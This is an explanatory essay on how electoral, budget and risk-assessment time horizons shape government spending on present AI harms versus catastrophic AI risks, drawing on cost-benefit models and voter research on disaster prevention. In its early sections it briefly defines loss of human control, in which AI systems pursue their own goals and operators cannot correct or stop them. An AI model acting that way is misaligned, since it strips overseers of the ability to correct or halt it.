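# How policy time horizons shape which AI risks governments invest in

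## What is a policy time horizon, and which AI risks compete for public money?

A policy time horizon is the number of years ahead over which a government counts costs and benefits when it makes a decision. Governments choose one, openly or not, whenever they fund a school, a pension or a flood wall, and they now have to choose one for artificial intelligence. A minister with a single budget for AI risks could fund a unit that pursues fraud and deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video made with AI), and within a year tell parliament how many websites it had closed and how many victims it had warned. The minister could instead fund research on how people might keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's. If that research succeeds, people will keep control of those systems, but nobody will be able to show that the money was the reason.

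Governments fund both short-term and longer-term work on AI risks. In November 2026 the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security announced a Threat Disruption Center against scams and cybercrime. On the day of the launch, Greig (2026) reported in *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* that the firm supplying the centre's technology said it had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and had identified 101 new fraud networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, does longer-term work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it another £120 million to keep the country "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks". That understanding may well be worth more than action against 1,600 websites, but its benefits are much harder to explain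 in a speech.

### Three horizons in one government

A government works to several time horizons at once, so calling it short-sighted or far-sighted is an incomplete description. Britain is a convenient example of how these horizons differ because it publishes most of its own.

The political horizon is the time left until the next election. British general elections can be no more than five years apart, and the Institute for Government's *Calling a general election* gives 15 August 2029 as the latest date for the next one. The prime minister can call it earlier, but Andy Burnham has ruled that out, according to *Burnham rules out early general election amid polling lead for Labour* (Lynch, Meakin-Durrant and Lithgow, 2026). A minister deciding in December 2026 therefore has between two years and two years and eight months. The horizon shrinks until the election, then resets to up to five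 years. The government also partly controls its length, which is an electoral advantage. The Institute for Government cites research that prime ministers who choose the date gain, on average, a bonus of 6% in vote share and 12% in seats.

The fiscal horizon is the period for which a government has set budgets. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day spending up to the financial year 2028-29 and capital investment up to 2029-30. The Resolution Foundation's *A healthy State?* (2025) pointed out that these settlements, which cover about half of all public spending, run through to the next election. Britain's fiscal horizon therefore largely follows its political one, and a ten-year research programme depends on promised rather than budgeted money after its third or fourth year. A government can also postpone decisions within the budget period. The Institute for Government's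 *John Healey’s underwhelming budget punts big decisions into 2027* (2026) criticises the October 2026 Budget for this in its title.

The analytic horizon is the number of years that officials count in a risk assessment or a cost-benefit study. Britain's National Risk Register, a public ranking of emergencies by likelihood and impact, uses two. For the 2023 edition, which covered 89 risks, the government assessed malicious risks over two years and non-malicious ones over five, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. A minister's answer of October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), still gave the register's span as the next two to five years. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that the reasonable worst case happens at least once within the assessment period, so the same danger scores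 as more likely if officials look further ahead. The government assesses the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen over two years and a natural outbreak of a similar disease over five.

The Cabinet Office (2023) lengthened the window for non-malicious risks to five years in the same revision that limited the register to acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. Since July 2025, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) has covered 26 medium- to long-term risks separately, for risk and resilience practitioners.

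These horizons affect a decision at different points. A minister may want to prepare for a danger in 2035, have no budget after 2030, and receive risk papers that cover only the years up to 2031. A thirty-year rail plan in a country that votes every three years has a long analytic horizon and a short political one. A claim that longer horizons change spending therefore needs to specify which horizon. Some of the disagreement in research on long-term policy probably comes from scholars measuring different ones.

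### Present harms and catastrophic AI risks

Present harms are damage that AI systems already do. The most familiar is fraud with cloned voices and faces. Another is biased decisions, as when software marks down loan or benefit applicants from one group for no good reason. AI-assisted cyberattacks are also present harms. In CNA's *Scammers are using AI to commit crimes at speed* (2026), a specialist at the Singapore police's new Cyber Command describes hackers using AI to help write malicious code and find weaknesses to exploit.

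Governments know less about the size of these harms than their visibility suggests. Americans reported $20.9 billion in cyber scam losses to the FBI in 2025, according to Greig. That figure excludes unreported losses. AI played some part in the reported losses, but the figure does not separate scams that used AI from scams that did not.

Catastrophic AI risks are possible AI-related events that could cause very large losses. One example is a pandemic from a pathogen engineered with an AI system's help. Another is loss of human control over AI, where systems act on their own goals and their operators cannot correct or stop them. A third is a cyberattack that shuts down power and water across a country.

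The two groups of risks compete for the same few technical specialists, legislative time and ministers' attention, as well as for money. Present harms have an advantage because they already have victims, complaint statistics and police forces with budgets that can be extended. Money for one group may not always come at the expense of the other, and some spending serves both.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

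Public debate usually sorts these risks into a near-term camp and a long-term camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels run together four separate dimensions, each of them a spectrum:

- capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or much further off;
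- certainty: whether people understand the issue well or have to speculate about it;
- extremity: whether the concern is with harm at any scale or with very large harm in particular.

The first two are about time. The other two are closer to reasons for caring about an issue, and they often conflict, because the largest possible harms tend to be the least certain. Confusing the four leads people to misunderstand each other's arguments. One of the paper's examples is the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey evidence that experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now. Ministers can make the same mistake by assuming that an uncertain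 risk is distant or that a distant risk is small.

Five AI harms fall on the four dimensions roughly as follows.

| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | Today's systems | Immediate | Well documented | Many victims, mostly limited losses |
| Biased automated decisions | Today's systems | Immediate, with possible effects over decades | Documented now; lasting effects unclear | Moderate, but can accumulate |
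| AI-assisted cyberattack | Today's systems, and worse with better ones | Immediate | Attacks certain, worst case uncertain | From one firm's losses to a national outage |
| AI-aided biological attack | Partly today's systems | Possible within a few years | Disputed | Up to a pandemic |
| Loss of human control | Mostly more advanced systems | Unknown date, possibly permanent | Disputed | Extreme |

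Only the first and last rows match the stereotypes. Cyberattack fits them least, because it already does harm and could also cause a catastrophe. The UK package of October 2026 includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A minister doesn't need a long time horizon to justify that money, because recent break-ins are reason enough, and the same work should also reduce the chance of a national outage.

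AI-aided biology is also hard to classify, for a different reason. The danger is extreme, but its probability is debatable. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says only that more capable AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity". Yet the laboratory, which has £100 million of public money, will start with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Both would help in an ordinary outbreak even if no one ever misused an AI system. Estimates of government spending on catastrophic risk can therefore depend on how they classify this £100 million.

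The biased-decisions row shows the opposite gap. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that the two-camp picture leads researchers to neglect the long-run effects of existing AI, such as inequalities that become hard to reverse, and the "medium-term" effects of the next five to ten years. That period is awkward for British policy because it lies beyond the longest possible parliament, the current spending plans and the risk register's longer window.

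The paper is about how researchers choose topics, and its categories do not transfer perfectly to budgets. A minister also cares whether anyone will notice success, which none of the four categories covers. For example, vaccine stockpiles and fraud prevention both deal with well-understood problems, but only fraud prevention produces monthly figures.

### Policy investment and presentist bias

Political scientists call the minister's harder option a policy investment, meaning a policy that imposes costs on society now for larger benefits later. Alan Jacobs developed the concept to explain why some governments make such investments and others avoid them. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008) illustrates it with two pension cuts that take the same amount from the same people. If the government spends the savings on tax cuts this year, it moves money between groups. If it pays down debt instead,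 and so lowers future interest payments, it moves resources from the present to the future.

Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand professor of public policy, stresses in *Governing for the Future* (2014) that policy investment includes regulating private behaviour as well as spending public money. A rule that AI developers must pass safety tests before releasing a model is an investment in this sense even if it costs the treasury almost nothing, because users wait longer for products and firms pay for testing. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) separates the choice of how much cost to accept today from the choice of who bears it. A testing rule puts the cost first on AI companies, which are better organised to object than the taxpayers who would fund a bigger AISI.

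Presentist bias, which many writers call political short-termism, is the tendency to favour near-term benefits over larger later ones. Scholars use the term in two senses. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, means a bias in the laws in favour of present over future generations. Boston, in Victoria University of Wellington's *Professor Jonathan Boston reflects on governing for the future*, uses it more broadly for the tendency of elected governments to think and act for the short term. The broader sense is more useful here because most of the people whom an AI catastrophe in the 2030s would hurt are alive now, and the adults among them can vote. The usual explanation for neglect of the future, that future people cannot vote, therefore explains little on that timescale. The remaining explanations are politicians' focus on the next election and voters' doubts about whether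 the promised benefit will ever arrive.

Low spending on catastrophic AI risk does not by itself prove bias, because the definition requires the later benefit to be larger, and people disagree in good faith about whether it is. Boston regards the underfunding of US Social Security as a fairly clean case of short-termism, since the liabilities are predictable and the options well known, yet governments delayed anyway. He is more careful about climate change, where uncertainty, the difficulty of collective action between countries and disputes over who should pay all contribute to weak policy. Loss of control over AI looks much more like the climate case, and is probably harder still, because there is no long record of measurements.

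The bias toward the short term is not a fixed property of democracies. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that democracy has this bias built in, but also that democracies do well on an index of solidarity between generations. Boston's interviewees widely agreed that the bias exists, but he rejected the view that it is inevitable, citing American interstate highways, which took a generation to plan and complete. If governments vary this much, the length of their policy horizons is an obvious possible explanation.

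Applied to AI, the hypothesis is that governments with longer horizons devote more of their spending and lawmaking to catastrophic risks. If so, spending should tilt towards present harms as an election approaches, and a government with secure multi-year budgets should fund more research with no visible product than one that negotiates its budget every year. Differences in horizon should explain less if dangerous systems arrive before August 2029, because even a government that looks no further than its own term would then have reason to act. The rival explanations are that governments doubt the danger is real, that they wait for a focusing event (a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem up the agenda), or that companies, security agencies or competition with other states steer the money.

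## How does the planning horizon change what preventing a catastrophe is worth?

Economists value a prevention programme by adding up, year by year, the losses they expect it to avoid. The planning horizon is the year in which they stop adding. The sum is:

expected benefit = sum over years t = 1 to H of r × p × L / (1 + d)^t

Here p is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, L is the monetary loss if it does, and r is the share of the risk that the programme removes. The discount rate, d, is the percentage by which benefits count for less with each year of delay, and H is the horizon in years. A programme passes a cost-benefit test if the sum is larger than its cost.

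### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-aided attack would kill 1% of Britain's 68 million people, and that the government values preventing each death at £2 million. L is then £1.36 trillion. Suppose also that the attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and that a programme with a one-off cost of £1 billion would permanently cut that risk by a tenth. Each year of protection is worth £136 million before discounting. Britain's discount rate is now 3%.

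The programme's benefit is about £0.62 billion over five years, which is less than its cost, and about £2.7 billion over thirty years, which is well above its cost. It breaks even in the ninth year.

| Yearly probability of the attack | Benefit over 5 years | Benefit over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% from the first year | £0.62 billion (fails) | £2.7 billion (passes) |
| 0.5% from the first year | £3.1 billion (passes) | £13.3 billion (passes) |
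| 0.1%, starting only in year 11 | Nothing (fails) | £1.5 billion (passes) |

For a steady risk, the choice between a five-year and a thirty-year horizon changes whether the programme passes a cost-benefit test only if the yearly probability is between about 0.04% and 0.16%. The programme fails on both horizons below that range and passes on both above it. The horizon can also decide the result when the danger starts late. If it starts in year 11, a five-year analysis counts no benefit from preventing it, however probable it is.

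A cut-off also reduces the estimated value of prevention much more than ordinary discounting does. In the first row, stopping at year five has the same effect as discounting all thirty years at about 22%, a rate no finance ministry would publicly defend.

The horizon matters in this example because the cost comes first. If the programme instead cost £100 million a year and protected people only in the year of the spending, it would pass whatever the horizon, because each year's £136 million of benefit would exceed that year's cost. At £200 million a year, it would fail whatever the horizon. Some AI spending, such as testing models that companies will replace within months, is close to this pattern. The horizon matters far more for basic research on controlling advanced systems, or for training specialists who will be useful in ten years, which fit Jacobs's idea of a policy investment much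 better.

The horizon can also change which of two good programmes ranks higher. For example, a £1 billion anti-fraud unit might prevent £400 million of losses a year for three years, until criminals adapt. Any horizon of three years or more captures its full benefit of £1.13 billion. The unit beats the programme against the 0.1% attack over five years but loses to it over ten years or more. A minister who funds the unit on a five-year view is acting rationally, because the unit passes the test.

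### The official discount rates

Britain's discount rate was 3.5% until this autumn. In September, the Treasury announced a cut to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. On 28 October 2026, Chancellor John Healey confirmed the cut in the Budget and officials updated HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the government's manual for judging whether proposals are worth their cost.

The cut followed an independent review by two economists, Freeman and Groom (2026). *Green Book Discount Rate Review* breaks the old 3.5% rate into three parts. Half a percentage point was for impatience, and two points were for the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The remaining point was an adjustment for catastrophic risk, which covered existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. This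 adjustment makes sense for a railway, which is worthless if a disaster leaves nobody to use it. It is odd for a programme meant to make the disaster less likely, because the danger itself becomes a reason to count the programme's benefits for less.

Freeman and Groom kept a one-point addition for ordinary projects, but now because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy, which makes them riskier. For what they call social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, they recommended a reduction instead, to a rate of 1.5%, with the Treasury's agreement case by case. These projects bring the most benefit when society is in serious trouble and each pound of benefit matters more. At 1.5%, the thirty-year benefit in the example rises from £2.7 billion to £3.3 billion. An AI biosecurity programme would have a strong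 claim to this rate, and an anti-fraud unit would have almost none. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and they will review the rate every five years.

American agencies use a wider range of discount rates. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which oversees federal regulation from the White House, tells agencies to run their analyses at both 3% and 7%. The Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3%. The choice of rate matters most for dangers that arrive later. At 7%, preventing the risk that starts in year 11 is worth only £0.73 billion over thirty years, so the £1 billion programme fails the cost-benefit test even with the long horizon.

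Since 2018, HM Treasury has allowed British officials to extend calculations of this kind to 125 years. Over the National Risk Register's two-year window for malicious risks, the same programme is worth £0.26 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on whether officials start from the Treasury's rules or the Register.

### The politician's sum

The formula so far gives a programme's value to the public. For a politician who cares about staying in power, each year's term should also be multiplied by the chance of still being in office that year and by the share of the benefit for which voters give credit.

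Suppose a government is certain to hold office for three years and has a 50% chance of holding it for the next five, with that chance halving in each parliament afterwards. The thirty-year benefit in the first row then falls from £2.7 billion to about £0.88 billion, which is what the public would get with a horizon of just over seven years. The benefit for the risk that starts in year 11 falls from £1.5 billion to £0.16 billion. If voters also credit the government with only a quarter of the benefit, the £0.88 billion drops to £0.22 billion. The politician weighs this against full, immediate blame for a £1 billion bill.

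As a danger comes closer, a government's chance of still holding office matters less, because the benefits of prevention fall within its current term. The share of the credit it gets for prevention stays the same however near the danger is. A government could look far enough ahead, believe the forecasts, and still neglect a threat due next year because voters don't reward it for events that never happen. How much voters reward prevention is an empirical question, and the answer matters more for AI if timelines are short.

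### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley applied this kind of calculation to the US government, using real risk estimates. They were responding to longtermists, who are particularly concerned with how humanity's distant future goes. Some longtermists argue for preventing extinction mainly because of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democratic government could sustain such a policy. They ask instead how much prevention the standard method supports when it gives no weight to distant generations.

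They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

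Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade would cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point cut would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. With all the costs at the start of the decade, all the benefits at the end and a 7% discount rate, the benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.5 points. With that cut, the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

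To be conservative, Shulman and Thornley place all the benefits in year ten, so a government with a five-year horizon would count none of them. If the same cut in risk is spread evenly over the decade, the benefit in the first five years is still about $520 billion at a 7% discount rate, which exceeds the full ten-year cost. On these numbers, a long horizon is not needed to justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley note one reason to doubt this, which is that the dangerous period for AI and pandemics might be more than a decade away.

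The package is also a weaker argument for AI spending than its headline suggests. Its itemised costs come to about $320 billion, nearly all for biological defence, while AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion". AI accounts for more than half of the total estimated risk but about 3% of the cost, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

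### Jones's model of AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looked at AI alone. In his model a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The risk arrives once, after T years, and spending makes it smaller. Spending should rise until the last dollar given up hurts as much as the extra safety helps. Jones writes this condition as:

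s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by one year's consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, v is about 180. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right side is 1.8%.

Jones's full model assumes a 1% risk of catastrophe arriving after ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best annual spending is 16.9% of GDP if the risk is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away, because a longer wait leaves more time to spread the effort. A government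 would count the benefit of this spending only if its planning horizon reached the year in which the risk arrives. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing was best in 33% of them, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones summed up the finding as support for spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

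These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. With GDP per person at about $85,000, spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs each American around $134,000. In return, each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This appears to be because the model compares the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending continues for ten. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case returns only about 42 cents, and the model's optimal spending would be zero.

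There is still a case for spending on AI risk, but it is more convincing for small budgets than for large ones. One per cent of GDP for a decade costs about $8,500 a person, which is worth paying if it cuts the risk of death by about 0.085 percentage points, a twelfth of Jones's 1%. Nobody knows whether so much money could achieve that, because the field has never had a budget near that size. The first $10 billion would have to achieve far less to be worthwhile. If it removed a thousandth of the half-point that Jones treats as removable, it would save 1,650 American lives in expectation, worth $16.5 billion before discounting. On Jones's curve, each early dollar is about as productive as the next, but in a small research field the first few billion would probably do much more good than the hundredth billion. Shulman and Thornley's sum for AI, around $1 billion a year, is about three hundred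 times smaller than Jones's minimum and much easier to defend.

### Guessed inputs and very small probabilities

Both calculations rest on probabilities that nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three and acknowledge that machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in one survey when the wording changed slightly. Their main reply is that the figures don't need to be accurate, because it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. In the worked example, a minister with a thirty-year horizon only has to judge whether the yearly risk is above 0.04%, which is easier than judging whether it is 0.1% or 0.5%.

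They have a better reply for pandemics, because the calculation doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this would remove a fifth of the existing risk. The pandemic measures in their package cost less than $32 billion a year. There is no such historical record for loss of control over AI, but the same argument supports defences against AI-aided pandemics, because vaccines and early detection work whatever the origin of the disease.

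The share of risk removed, r, is the less well-supported input. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Jones draws his measure of effectiveness at random from almost the whole range between zero and one. This reflects how little is known, but it makes the average depend on where the range ends. For some AI measures, r could even be negative. For example, a testing regime that wrongly reassured ministers might lead them to allow a system they would otherwise have stopped.

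A different worry is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate the sum. If L includes trillions of possible future people, any probability above zero can justify almost any cost, and the result depends mostly on the least reliable number in the calculation. Leaving out distant generations puts a ceiling on L. Even if the catastrophe killed all 68 million people in Britain, the loss at £2 million each would be £136 trillion. If the yearly chance of that were one in a million, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would justify spending about £14 million a year, which is substantial for a research group but too little to displace police funding.

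The ceiling doesn't help a minister who faces many such claims at once. Advocates for each danger can propose a probability just high enough to pass, and officials have little evidence for choosing between them. Present harms rarely raise this problem, because a fraud unit's p is close to one and its L comes from crime reports. A department that trusts only measured inputs will therefore favour present harms, even with a thirty-year horizon and a discount rate of zero.

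## Do voters punish governments that spend on prevention?

Politicians who believe that prevention loses votes will avoid it, even when a cost-benefit analysis favors it. The best evidence on whether they are right comes from American spending on floods, storms and earthquakes, and none of it shows voters punishing prevention. Researchers disagree about whether voters reward it. This matters almost as much, because a government with many uses for its money can easily drop a policy that wins no votes.

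### The theory that elections favour the present

The economist William Nordhaus gave this worry its standard form in 1975, with a model of a government that cares only about re-election. Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, sets out a simple version with two periods and an election at the end of the second. Voters dislike both unemployment and inflation, but by election day they have partly forgotten the first period:

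discontent on election day = V₁ / (1 + ρ) + V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the discontent that voters felt in each period, and ρ is the rate at which they forget. If ρ is 1, discontent from the first period counts half as much as discontent from the second. Voters expect inflation to stay at its previous level, and unemployment falls only when inflation turns out higher than they expected. The government therefore slows the economy just after an election and lets inflation rise above expectations just before the next. Unemployment is low on polling day and rises afterwards.

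Looking back on the model, Nordhaus (1989) concluded that because voters judge governments on their past record, "the political system has a short time horizon". Several writers on long-term policy have since applied the argument to climate change and other distant problems. It doesn't transfer exactly, because ρ discounts the past rather than the future. A government in his model could pay for a flood defence in its first year and lose little support by the election, but it would gain nothing unless voters noticed the benefit by then. The theory therefore predicts that voters will give governments little reward for prevention, and that governments will do less of it as an election approaches.

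About half of the early tests supported the original model. It also had a theoretical weakness, because voters who understand the trick will expect the higher inflation and the trick will stop working. Rogoff and Sibert revived the cycle in 1988 by assuming that voters are rational but learn only after a delay how competent their government is. A government can then spend heavily to look competent and hide the harmful effects for a while. This works because voters lack information, even if they care a great deal about the future. The research on disasters also depends on whether voters lack information or care little about the future.

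### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the theory on election results. They gathered data on federal disaster spending, disaster damage and votes in 3,141 American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, leaving out Alaska, which does not report votes by county. They separated relief, which is money spent after a disaster on things like payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, which is money spent beforehand on things like flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. They counted spending in the three years before each election and compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties, such as regular flooding or a habit of voting Republican, could not by themselves produce the result.

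Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The estimate was slightly negative, and even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was only about a seventh of the effect of a similar proportional increase in relief.

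Voters' reward for relief spending was also modest. At $27,000 a vote, a billion dollars would win about 37,000 votes in a country where some 100 million people voted, so it would matter mainly in places that decide elections. Even so, counties that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the previous election received 1.8% more relief, while preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

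Between 1985 and 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and five cents before the 2004 election. Excluding the firefighting grants that followed the September 11 attacks, the 2004 figure was one cent.

### Where the $15 comes from

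Healy and Malhotra's best-known figure is that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in future damage. They reached it in four steps:

1. Counties with 1% more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles had 0.105% less damage in the current one, after allowing for earlier damage and relief.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle in the later part of the period, so a 0.105% reduction saves about $49.4 million.
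3. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% more costs $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 per dollar within a single cycle.
4. Defences go on working after that cycle, but they wear out. With interest at 4% a year and depreciation at 6%, each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the one before. The whole series adds up to about $15.

The reported margin of error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total, so preparedness pays for itself even at the low end, but the exact ratio is uncertain. Healy and Malhotra also warn that $15 is an average. If officials fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less. But the calculation leaves out the value of lives saved, because the damage figures cover only property and crops.

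By one estimate, adding $1 a person to preparedness spending in the 2000 cycle, about $291 million in total, would have left the public better off by about $4.07 billion.

### Testing why voters ignored it

Impatience does not seem to explain why voters did not reward preparedness spending, because money spent in the year before an election won no more votes than money spent earlier. Voters may also struggle to tell which president to thank for a project that takes a decade, but this does not seem to be the reason either. Projects that started and finished within a single term, about 45% of preparedness spending, won no more votes than the rest. Voters did not respond to very large projects either.

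Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded direct relief payments to individuals but not collective relief, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris. They could not tell whether preventive grants to households would have won more votes than other preparedness spending, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals. They also had no measure of news coverage, so they could not check whether voters had heard of the projects.

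They still called voters myopic, meaning unwilling to spend before a disaster happens. They inferred this preference from how people voted.

### What people choose when someone asks them

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) measured public preferences on disaster spending directly. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using quotas and weights because neither sample was random. They defined prevention for respondents as "when government spends ahead to prevent a future disaster" and relief as spending later to respond, and warned them that spending more might mean higher taxes.

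Asked whether the government should prioritise prevention or relief, 69% of respondents chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support for spending more on it was weaker in these groups, at close to half. The gap matters because respondents can rank prevention first without accepting any extra spending.

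Gilens and colleagues tested in several ways whether people's stated preference for prevention was sincere. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Respondents then read nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief, in random order. Afterwards, support for prioritising prevention averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.55 for relief. The COVID-19 pandemic may have raised the figures somewhat, since support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, but respondents still put prevention first.

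Each respondent also rated two hypothetical governors seeking re-election, one who had increased spending on prevention and one who had not, and then did the same for relief. The governors who spent more had "increased taxes and cut other government programs to pay for it". Spending on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention and 1.5 with relief.

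Referendum results give weaker evidence that voters support prevention than they first appear to. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters in those elections, but one more defeat would have put prevention below that average. Legislatures also tend to hold these votes at favorable times, sometimes just after a disaster. The results do show that voters will approve substantial spending on specific projects, including $800 million for flood mitigation in Texas.

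In an earlier experiment, reported in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans how they would split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Having to divide a budget leaves people less room to simply agree that preparedness is good. The median respondent gave it 48%. Bechtel and Mannino stressed that this was less than half and wrote of voter opposition to preparedness. Gilens and colleagues read it as support, which is the more natural reading because federal authorities had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

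Bechtel and Mannino also told a randomly chosen third of respondents that more investment beforehand could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than the comparison group, which allocated $44 million on average. Even the comparison group wanted far more prevention than the government was funding. Respondents who had lived through disasters did not favor preparedness more than others did, and more patient respondents favored it only slightly more.

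### How voters can want prevention and not reward it

The two sets of results conflict only if voters know what their governments have done. In the governor experiment every respondent knew, because Gilens and colleagues told them. In a real county, few people hear that a levee has been raised, and the news tends to cover a disaster's current impact. Healy and Malhotra had listed this as a possible explanation.

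People also seem to judge the past and the future differently. An American experiment by Prior and colleagues, included in Ogami's review, found that people discount future policy benefits only modestly and give them more weight than equally distant past benefits. People judge future policy when they answer survey questions about what the government should do next, but past policy when they vote on an incumbent's record.

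Who pays for relief probably matters as well. Taxpayers across the country fund federal relief, so a flooded county pays only a small share of the cost of the aid it receives. The hypothetical governors paid for relief with higher taxes and cuts in the respondents' own state, and it won them very little support. Some of the reward that Healy and Malhotra measured may be gratitude for relief that taxpayers elsewhere mostly funded.

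Legislators add to the problem by misreading their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public across the United States. The public cared equally about preparedness and relief, and both legislators and the public were open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief and assume that spending on it will help them win re-election. A legislator who believes this has no reason to publicise prevention projects, so voters never hear of them and the belief is never tested.

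This account still lacks decisive evidence from a real election in which voters learned about prevention and rewarded it. The nearest case is Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and made the effort visible by working with local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call the result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

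Public interest in disaster prevention can fade quickly, as it did in New Orleans. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions were not identical, but the drop is too large for the wording to explain all of it.

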